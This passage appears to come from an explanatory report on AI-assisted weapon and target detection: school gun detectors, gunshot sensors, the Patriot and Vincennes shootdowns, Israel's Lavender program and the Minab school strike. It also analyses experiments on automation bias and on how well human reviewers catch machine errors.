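A patrol robot would have the same trouble detecting a hidden gun. Unlike a fixed camera, it could move to get a better view, but it can watch only one place at a time, so a robot in the corridor would have been no help in the cafeteria.

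### The clarinet

Human reviewers apparently failed to catch a software error at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, describes how software from the Pennsylvania company ZeroEyes identified a student's clarinet as a gun. ZeroEyes' analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before notifying the school or the police, but the school went into a "code red" lockdown and police responded.

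The principal told parents that there had been no threat, but asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. The student may have been holding the clarinet like a rifle, which would make the analysts' mistake easier to understand, since a long dark object in that position would look threatening to many people. A music teacher in the corridor would probably have recognised the instrument at once.

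ZeroEyes told Undark that its analysts see no live video and that their screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. This protects students' privacy, but it also means that analysts do not see what happened before an alert. If the student had just taken the clarinet out of its case, someone watching the corridor would have known what it was.

The Kenwood reviewers also had a picture. Omnilert's staff did no better with it and approved the alert, but the district's safety officials and the police sergeant recognised the bag. A second review by different people can therefore be worth the extra minute, provided nobody acts on the alert before that review is finished.

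### Gunshot sensors

Gunshot sensors record only sound, so there is no picture to check. ShotSpotter, the best-known American system, uses microphones on roofs and lamp posts. When several of them pick up a bang, software estimates where it came from by comparing when the sound reached each microphone. It also assesses whether the sound was a gunshot, and a reviewer at the company can listen to the recording before the police get an alert.

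In August 2021 Chicago's Office of Inspector General published an analysis of 50,176 alerts from gunshot-detection microphones between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun-related crime in only about 9 percent of cases. In some of the others, someone may have fired a gun and left before the police arrived, so the figure is a poor measure of the microphones' accuracy.

The inspector general also found that some officers had used the frequency of past alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching people there. If many of those alerts were false or unconfirmed, residents could become suspects partly because of sounds near their homes. A patrol robot could cause the same problem if its owner sent it most often to the places with the most past alerts.

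Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024. Other American cities kept it, and its maker now calls itself SoundThinking.

### Walk-through scanners

Detecting weapons with a scanner at a door is much easier than with cameras, because people pass through the scanner at close range. The Massachusetts company Evolv sells scanners that use AI to detect concealed weapons without making people empty their pockets. In October 2022 a student at Thomas R. Proctor High School in Utica, New York, carried a large knife through one and stabbed a classmate, Ehni Ler Htoo. The school district then put away the equipment, which had cost $3.7 million, and bought much cheaper traditional metal detectors.

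Htoo sued in November 2023. Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS’ new weapons detectors* (2023) reports that Evolv paid for a test report it presented as "fully independent", and that its executives were allowed to edit findings of poor performance on knives. Htoo also accuses school staff and city police of operating the scanners incorrectly, so they may share the blame for the missed knife. The edited report could have done wider harm than those errors, because it could have misled every other school that relied on it.

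The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, accused Evolv of deceptively advertising its ability to detect weapons. A November 2024 settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to let schools cancel their contracts.

That summer New York City had tried Evolv's scanners for 30 days at 20 subway stations. According to the police, 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. About 9 percent of the alerts were for real weapons, and about 4 percent of the scans produced false alarms. At that rate, a station that scanned 50,000 passengers a day would have more than 2,000 false alarms. The scanners may have found no guns because nobody scanned was carrying one, or because they missed some.

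The New York police had not signed a contract with Evolv when they released these results in October 2024. Other customers had already bought the equipment or kept buying it. Baltimore's city schools, which are separate from the county's, have a $5.5 million deal with the company, Parker and Pryce reported in The Baltimore Sun. After the Kenwood incident, a city councilman called for better safeguards in the city schools too.

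The scanners do find some weapons. Undark mentions that police arrested a student after a loaded gun was found in his backpack. A buyer still needs to know how many weapons the scanners missed and how well an ordinary metal detector would have performed at the same door.

### What nobody can tell from the public record

Seminole County's school district, which includes the school in Oviedo, pays $250,000 for its ZeroEyes subscription and calls the system an effective deterrent. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it. Alerts would not record a person who left a gun at home because of the system, and Jacobs reports that the district has declined to disclose whether the system has ever stopped an actual threat.

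Shootings are too rare for a small comparison of schools with and without detectors to show much. Omnilert says that more than 600 schools use its software. If one school in 10,000 had a shooting each year, there would be one about every 17 years on average among those 600, even if the software deterred nobody. A decade without a shooting would therefore be weak evidence that the software worked. Districts that buy detectors may also hire guards or lock more doors, which makes the software's effect harder to isolate.

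Misses are much harder to count than false alarms. If a system mistakes a clarinet for a gun, someone eventually discovers the error, but if a student carries a pistol past a camera and then takes it home, probably nobody finds out. The misses that become known are mostly those followed by violence. The false alarms that make the news are also unusual, because reviewers cancel most false alarms. Neither error rate can therefore be estimated from news stories.

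Successes are no better documented. Julian Jones, a Baltimore County councilman, said that officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert "captured valuable information that helped prevent bad outcomes". Without details of those cases, nobody else can tell whether the system found a real gun or a toy, or whether a teacher would have noticed it anyway. Undark cites a 2024 paper in the *Security Journal* that found little or no empirical evidence that AI systems had prevented shootings in real places such as schools. Beidi Dong, a criminologist who co-wrote the paper, says that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how successful they are in the real world.

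The companies could answer some of these questions with records they probably already have. They could publish how many objects their software flagged, how many of those their reviewers rejected, and how many of the remaining alerts involved real guns. To estimate how often the systems miss weapons, they could let independent testers carry dummy weapons past cameras in schools closed for the holidays. They have a fair reason to keep the location of blind spots secret, but an attacker would learn little from totals.

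Jacobs writes that ZeroEyes has released little data on its accuracy, false alarms or verified interventions, although its system operates in 43 states. Customers could demand these figures before signing a contract. But in several states where the company has registered lobbyists, lawmakers have passed purchasing rules that effectively make it the only approved supplier, so schools there cannot threaten to buy from a competitor.

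## Telling enemies from friends, civilians and people surrendering

A camera that detects a real gun in a school has found a problem, because almost nobody may carry one there, but guns are everywhere in a war, and a soldier who sees one still has to work out who is holding it and what that person is doing. Software sometimes gets this wrong. In other cases the software's data were right and the crew misread them, or planners chose the wrong building because their intelligence file was outdated.

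### Legal status and appearance

The law of armed conflict protects people according to their status and conduct. It lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers and, according to a 2024 statement by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), members of organised armed groups and people who directly participate in hostilities. Other civilians are protected, and a civilian who joins the fighting loses that protection only while he takes part. A soldier who surrenders, or is too wounded or ill to fight, is protected as long as he attempts no hostile act and does not try to escape.

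A camera cannot see any of this directly, and the same sight can fit a lawful target and a protected person:

| What the camera shows | Possible lawful target | Possible protected person |
|---|---|---|
| A man with a rifle | Enemy infantryman | Shopkeeper guarding his stock against looters |
| An enemy uniform | Soldier asleep or retreating | Medic, or a soldier too badly wounded to fight |
| Someone walking toward a position | Attacker | Soldier coming to surrender, or a civilian fleeing |
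| Someone lying still | Sniper | Wounded man |
| No uniform and no weapon | Member of an armed group's military wing | Any other civilian |

People who know a place can often tell who is an enemy and who isn't. A soldier who has watched a village for a month may know that the man with the rifle stands outside the pharmacy every evening, while a robot that arrived this morning would have to judge him by the rifle alone.

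Some doubt will usually remain about whether a person is a civilian. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Russia and Ukraine have joined but the United States and Israel have not, requires attackers to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. But classification software that scores a man at 51 percent soldier and 49 percent civilian will label him a soldier unless its developers have programmed it to do otherwise.

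### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Armies have partly solved the problem for their own aircraft with a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A radar site sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on the aircraft answers automatically. IFF can confirm only friends. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy, an airliner without military codes, or a friend whose equipment has failed.

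On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how this happened. The software recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a jet coming down to land met them. The battery tried to identify the aircraft but got no answer, most likely because the Tornado's IFF had lost power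 without warning its crew. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, which might have identified the Tornado if that part of its IFF still worked, but the battery did not have the codes loaded.

The Patriot crew now saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They knew little about the other aircraft in the area, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on teaching them to recognise false alarms.

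According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes. The British account seems better, since a transponder will fail sooner or later and the rules left little to stop the crew from firing when this one did.

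Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to its aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two missiles launched. The published summary does not explain why the jet looked like a missile.

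Agreement between observers is strong evidence only if their mistakes are likely to be independent. If two independent air-defence batteries each mistook one jet in 100 for a missile, both would misidentify only one jet in 10,000. Two batteries that use the same kind of software and receive each other's reports may be hardly more reliable than one.

The rarity of real threats made matters worse. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days of war but only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles engaged, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Patriot destroyed eight of the missiles and probably the ninth. But it operated largely automatically, a design suited to heavy missile attacks, and the encrypted IFF performed very poorly. Training exercises had shown the same weakness many times, and the board was puzzled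 that nobody had fixed it.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American batteries, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Friendly aircraft were therefore the target in 18 percent of engagements, although the batteries engaged only about one in 20,000 coalition flights.

Hawley warns against blaming the crews too much. Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training and procedures never covered this. The army had taught the crews to trust the software more than they should have, and they had no special reason to look for a mistake they didn't know the software made.

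### The *Vincennes* and Flight 655

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control. The crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* had such control on 3 July 1988, and they made the fatal errors themselves. The ship was fighting Iranian small boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used. About seven minutes after the ship detected the airliner, the captain decided to fire. All 290 people on the airliner died.

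The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and displays, had measured the aircraft's movement correctly. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the recorded data, which showed the airliner climbing, with the crew's testimony. But shortly before the captain's decision, a sailor began reporting that the airliner was descending, and he was eventually yelling. His own display would have shown the altitude rising. A medical team attributed his behaviour to stress and suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening rejects information that doesn't fit. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him.

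Both men already believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter, largely because of one IFF reading. An operator had picked up a code the F-14s were known to use. It may have come from a military aircraft still on the ground, because his equipment kept receiving signals from the area around the airport until someone changed its range by hand. The code never appeared again, but the crew continued to identify the aircraft as an F-14.

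The official investigation of the case found that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that its designers had left that job to people. Aegis supplied the right altitude, which should have made the crew doubt that they were under attack but would not have identified the aircraft. Later accounts often simplify the case to a machine that was right and a crew that ignored it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), for example, contradicts the investigation by stating that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this.

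The system may also have contributed to the altitude error. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how the computer changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to an American jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When the captain asked about the old number, he was told that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the American jet. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines the same mix-up as one possible explanation. If that explanation is correct, the radar and the sailors' reports were both accurate, but the reused number led the captain to apply a report about the jet to the airliner. The ship's large screens could not have exposed the mistake because they did not show altitude in real time.

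Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably did not settle the issue, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered repeated warnings. He added that if the aircraft had not been labelled an F-14, it would have kept its earlier label, "unidentified assumed hostile". If Crowe was right, correcting the altitude might not have saved the passengers. Under the "assumed hostile" label, the airliner had to be shown not to be a threat, though its crew probably had no idea a battle was under way.

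David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, correctly concluded that the airliner was a civilian flight because he saw a steady climb and no fighter radar. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the Aegis radar on the *Vincennes* gave a better picture than his own.

Patriot appears to have tracked the Tornado accurately, as Aegis did the airliner, Flight 655. The errors came later, when Patriot's software and the people using Aegis misinterpreted those tracks. A general rule to trust either the machine or the people would not have prevented both shootdowns. It would be more useful to teach crews which outputs deserve trust.

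Misidentification is still a problem. On 22 December 2024 USS *Gettysburg*, a cruiser of the same class as the *Vincennes*, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* for the defence publisher Janes. Both airmen ejected safely. The shootdown alone does not show whether software or sailors misidentified the jet.

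### Lavender

The Israeli army's Lavender program reportedly classified people in Gaza by records of how they had lived, whereas radars classify an aircraft by what it is doing now. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes a system that learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. An Israeli commander's guide to building such a system lists possible signs, such as changing phones every few months or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

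The officers said the system marked 37,000 people as potential targets at its peak. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. That check would detect a woman using a marked man's phone, but it would not detect his brother or son using it.

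If 10 percent of the 37,000 people on the list were errors, the program would have wrongly marked 3,700 people, or 0.16 percent of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The program could therefore have a very low false-alarm rate and still mark thousands of people wrongly. But the sample's error rate may not hold for the whole list. An officer said the army lowered the rating needed for a strike on days when targets ran short, which would normally bring in weaker matches.

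Some of the reported errors came from the data, such as when a civilian had the same name as a militant or used a militant's old phone. Others came from the definition of a militant. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had included civil defence workers among its examples of Hamas operatives. If a program then marked other civil defence workers as operatives, that would have been consistent with its training, and a check against the same definition might have counted those results as correct.

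Permissive rules added to the danger. Two of the officers said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. Even if the target had been identified correctly, civilians near him would not have been protected.

The IDF rejects much of this. It calls the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack, and denies using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also says its directives require an analyst to examine every target independently. Fortune (2024) noted that the officers were anonymous and that it could not verify their accounts.

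A December 2024 investigation by The Washington Post did not fully support either account. It found that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or its companion system, the Gospel, took between three minutes and five hours, much longer than 20 seconds. But at the start of the war, the army had cut the number of pieces of human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked with no corroboration, and another source said that sometimes the only check was that the target was male. Senior commanders could not tell from the reports they received whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source.

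Kahn and colleagues cite that investigation when they call the first reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect", which goes too far. Although the Post's findings cast doubt on whether 20 seconds was the normal review time throughout the war, they support the claim that some reviews were close to worthless. Kahn and colleagues are more convincing when they attribute the risk to the level of confidence that commanders accepted, because the program could not decide for commanders how much uncertainty to tolerate.

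The denial that the army scores people is also hard to accept. Three people familiar with the systems described the scores to the Post, and +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an army AI centre explained how such a system ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants. He also stressed that humans make the decisions. How carefully they made those decisions is still in dispute. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the army's systems.

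Besides identifying the target, an attacker must know who else is there. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In one example reported by the Post, software used for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings estimated how many residents remained in a district by counting phones connected to a nearby cell tower. The count missed people whose phones were off or out of power, and children who had no phone.

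### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, citing a Bloomberg report from that September, puts the number of children killed at 123. A UN-backed fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead in total.

The site of the Minab school had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and American databases still listed it as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that satellite images had shown changes for almost a decade, eventually including a playground and walls separating the school from the base. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting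 database, a problem that better cameras would not have solved.

AI mattered mainly because of what people expected it to do. The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps planners find and rank targets. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had relied on it too heavily, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true, and nobody may check the data if planners think the software does it and its maker thinks the planners do.

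No public evidence shows that an AI system selected the school by itself, and the Pentagon has not released its full investigation. The officials also blamed the pace of the campaign, which hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, and cuts to civilian protection staff. With more time, someone might have found the 2019 note. The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. Under that finding, the United States is responsible whatever part the software played.

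Palantir has since built tools that look for reasons to disqualify a target. This is a promising use of the same technology, since a false alarm causes a delay and another look. The tool would still need access to the database that contains the warning.

### Surrendering to a robot

In the summer of 2025, two Russian soldiers raised their hands to a group of Ukrainian ground robots and drones and followed their captors' orders, with no Ukrainian soldiers in sight. A pilot miles away was controlling the machines, and the unit's commander said his unit took the position without firing a shot. Kottasová and colleagues could not easily corroborate his claim that this was the first capture of its kind. The event shows that people can recognise a surrender through a robot's camera, but not that software could have done so.

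A machine judging alone would have had to detect much more than two human figures. A man's heat signature is practically the same before and after he surrenders, so a sentry turret that recognises people by heat and movement would register no difference. Software that tracks arms and hands could probably detect raised hands in a clear picture, but it would do worse in smoke, from directly overhead or with a man half hidden in a trench. Raised hands would also not be enough to identify a surrender. Someone about to throw a grenade lifts an arm too, while a badly wounded soldier may be unable to lift either. Other soldiers surrender by waving a cloth, dropping their rifles or lying face down.

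The machine would also have to follow the scene over time. A soldier who raises his hands with his rifle still slung on his back may be surrendering clumsily, and the easiest way to find out is to order him to put it down. The Russians' obedience was much better evidence of their intentions than their posture. A robot would therefore need a loudspeaker, commands in a language the soldiers understood, and software to judge whether they were complying or were too frightened or deafened to respond. It would also need to track each man separately, because one may surrender while the man beside him keeps shooting.

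To keep surrendering soldiers alive, a robot would have to recognise the surrender, stop its own attack and alert every drone and gun crew that might be aiming at their trench. Somebody would then have to guide the prisoners to a place where people could search and guard them.

Telling an attack from a surrender is hardest for a robot that holds a position. Ukraine's Third Army Corps says that one robot with a machine gun held off a Russian advance for 45 days. Anyone surrendering there might well have to walk toward the gun, as an attacker would. If the software treated every approach as an attack, it would fire on people whom the law protects because they are surrendering.

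A robot that overlooks a real surrender may kill someone who has stopped fighting. This is worse than the opposite error, in which the robot wrongly concludes that an attacker is surrendering and its owner may lose the machine. The difference is a reason to wait when in doubt, though a weaker one when the robot is guarding soldiers. An enemy who learned that raised hands stopped the robot from firing might also fake a surrender. The law forbids using a false surrender to kill or capture, but a commander could not count on every opponent to obey it.

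Designers could program the software to stop firing and call an operator at any possible sign of surrender, such as an empty hand, a white cloth or a man who has stopped moving. The software would then not have to judge whether the person was actually surrendering. This would fail if the radio link was down, or if the operator had so many alerts that he approved the next shot without looking properly.

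## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Organisations that use automated threat detection often promise that a person checks every alert before anyone acts on it. Baltimore County's schools and the Israeli army have both answered critics this way. Experiments show that a human check removes many errors. The check works worst when the picture is ambiguous, real threats are rare and the reviewer is in a hurry. A guard reviewing a robot's alerts may face all three conditions at once.

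### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong advice when one's own judgment or other evidence contradicts it, while algorithm aversion means rejecting its correct advice. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 showed something like automation bias when it trusted the computer's label. The crew of the *Vincennes* came closer to algorithm aversion, because they overlooked a correct altitude on their own displays.

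Fixing one of these errors does not fix the other. A guard who ignores every alert never shows automation bias, but he also rejects every correct alert. A guard can also make both errors in one shift, confirming a false alarm because the box on the screen looks convincing and later dismissing an alert about a real gun because the last thirty alerts were false.

Automation bias can also lead people to do nothing. People make what psychologists call an error of commission when they follow a system's wrong advice, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of both from aviation and from monitoring older automated systems. Omission is a particular danger with patrol robots, which raise no alert most of the time and are nearly always right not to. A guard who gets used to this may stop watching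 the video.

As a detector improves, it makes fewer mistakes, but people may be less likely to catch the ones that remain. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

### The West Point experiment

Most research on automation bias comes from civilian work. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

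The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, each person had to identify ten aircraft, with either 7 or 10 seconds for each. The first five were easier. In the last five, the picture could completely hide one of the three features.

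In most rounds, after giving a first answer, participants received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. To measure the two errors, the researchers used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those the picture showed enough for participants to check the advice.

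| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

On these figures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but rejected correct advice just as often. Both groups seem to have been much too sceptical of the AI.

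The percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of all the easier AI rounds, and the advice was wrong in only about half of those. A statistical model restricted to rounds with wrong advice predicted that the public would follow it 18.2 percent of the time and the cadets 8.3 percent. These rates include people whose first answer was already wrong, whom the advice could not mislead, so the rates must have been higher among people who started with the right answer.

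The 45 percent figure probably exaggerates algorithm aversion. If 702 people each complete five easier rounds and get AI advice in 45 percent of them, they get advice in about 1,580 rounds, which is almost the total. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the first answer already agreed with the advice. If so, someone who was right from the start and stayed right would count as having rejected correct advice. The experiment is much better evidence about automation bias than about algorithm aversion.

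The paper also reports how often people changed their answers at all, but its figures conflict. The text gives 11.6 percent for the public and 6.5 percent for the cadets, while the descriptive tables give 23 and 14 percent. The table above instead counts answers in the easier AI rounds, grouped by whether the advice was right.

One encouraging result in the text is that cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

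Kahn and colleagues think that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

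The participants were cadets rather than serving officers, and their wrong answers in the survey put no lives at risk. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in May 2025, and attitudes to advice labelled "AI" may have changed in between. The survey also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

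### Advice that is hard to check

People follow wrong advice much more often when they have little evidence of their own. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. They saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random.

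When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answers 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent, even though the robot had told them it could be wrong. Those who reversed their answers had been less confident in them than those who didn't, and people who thought the robot was intelligent reversed more often. A version projected on a screen was just as persuasive as the physical robot.

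A guard who glimpses something in a man's hand before the man turns away is in a similar position to the people who took this memory test, because he has only a brief memory to check the alert against. However, the researchers did not intend the test as a model of real targeting, and no army would knowingly buy a machine that gave random advice.

Expertise reduces people's tendency to accept a machine's mistakes but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent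 among very experienced ones.

AI advice can help experts overall even if it sometimes misleads them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice generally improved their estimates, but in about 7 percent of cases an expert gave up a correct estimate because the advice was wrong. This kind of automation bias is therefore not enough reason to remove the AI, although the patients in those cases would have been better off without it.

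### Why the two checks are not independent

Software and a reviewer may tend to make the same mistakes, just as the two Patriot batteries both mistook the same jet for a missile. The software passes on the harmless pictures that look most like threats, so a reviewer will catch fewer of these false alarms than his record on ordinary pictures suggests.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a face-recognition experiment, reported in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. Face-recognition software scores how similar two photographs are and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, in which the software mistakes two different people for the same person. The researchers collected false matches from four commercial programs, at settings that ranged from one false match per 1,000 comparisons to one per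 100,000. They then asked 801 untrained people to judge 12 pairs of photographs each, of which nine showed different people and three showed the same person.

The reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches at the loosest setting and 21 percent at the strictest. Their review still helped at the strictest setting, where they caught about 80 percent of the false matches. But the strict threshold had already removed the pairs that people find easy to tell apart, leaving those that look alike to both software and people.

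The strictest setting is still much safer overall. It produces a hundredth as many false matches as the loosest, but reviewers miss about two and a half times as large a share of them. The errors that survive both checks therefore fall to roughly a fortieth. They would fall to a hundredth if reviewers did equally well at both settings.

Other reviewers could do better or worse than these. Edakoth and colleagues chose the most similar pairs at each setting, and they expect trained examiners to catch more. But all the photographs were sharp, frontal and well lit, unlike most surveillance pictures, and the reviewers weren't told what the software had decided. The reviewers recognised only 67 percent of the true matches. The mix of pairs may have encouraged them to answer "different", but a guard with the same habit would let many wanted people through.

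The four programs were about equally accurate, but reviewers' error rates at the strictest setting varied nearly twofold between them. A buyer who compares only accuracy could therefore choose the program whose mistakes are hardest for the buyer's staff to spot.

Knowing the software's decision makes a reviewer even less independent. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which on-screen labels swayed people who had been told to ignore them. Reviewers can find this effect hard to notice in themselves. According to *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, masks made reviewers less accurate and more dependent on the software, but no less confident.

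Daily experience may not help much either. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) studied a system that screens passport applications for fraud by listing similar faces from a large database. Participants made errors in more than half of their searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system daily at work did no better than students.

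Some weapon-detection errors are probably easier for people to catch than others. Most people can see that a bag of crisps is not a gun, even when software mistakes it for one. But a replica pistol, or a dark umbrella held like a rifle, may fool both the software and the person reviewing its alerts, especially if the reviewer sees only a still picture.

### What a reviewer adds to the earlier example

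In the earlier invented example, a system screened 100,000 people, one of whom was an attacker. It raised about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 correct alerts. If a reviewer rejects 80 percent of the false alarms and keeps 95 percent of the correct alerts, about 20 false alarms and 0.90 correct alerts remain. This raises precision from 0.94 percent to 4.3 percent (0.90 / 20.90).

The reviewer keeps 95 percent of correct alerts and 20 percent of false alarms, which multiplies the odds that an alert is real by 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75. Officers who respond to the confirmed alerts will still meet about 22 harmless people for every attacker. The review also raises the chance of missing the attacker from 5 to almost 10 percent, because the reviewer sometimes rejects a correct alert.

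| False alarms rejected | Correct alerts kept | False alarms left | Attackers caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 100 | 95% | 0.94% |
| 80% | 95% | 20 | 90% | 4.3% |
| 80% | 67% | 20 | 64% | 3.1% |
| 96% | 95% | 4 | 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 95% | 1 | 90% | 47% |

The 67 percent row shows the result if the reviewer recognised real threats only as often as the untrained reviewers recognised true face matches. The 96 percent row uses the share of flagged objects that Omnilert's staff discarded in Baltimore County. Nobody knows how many real guns those staff would have kept, so the 95 percent beside it is an assumption.

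A second reviewer with the same error rates would raise the precision from 4.3 percent to about 18 percent if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. But the false alarms that reach the second reviewer are the ones the first has already mistaken for real. If the second reviewer caught only half of these, the precision would be about 8 percent. Someone with different information, such as a teacher in the corridor or a guard who can see the person's other hand, would probably help more than another person looking at the same picture.

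### Rare threats and frequent false alarms

The reviewer in this example sees about one real threat in every 106 alerts, which makes it hard to catch 95 percent of the threats. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target was cut from 50 to 1 percent.

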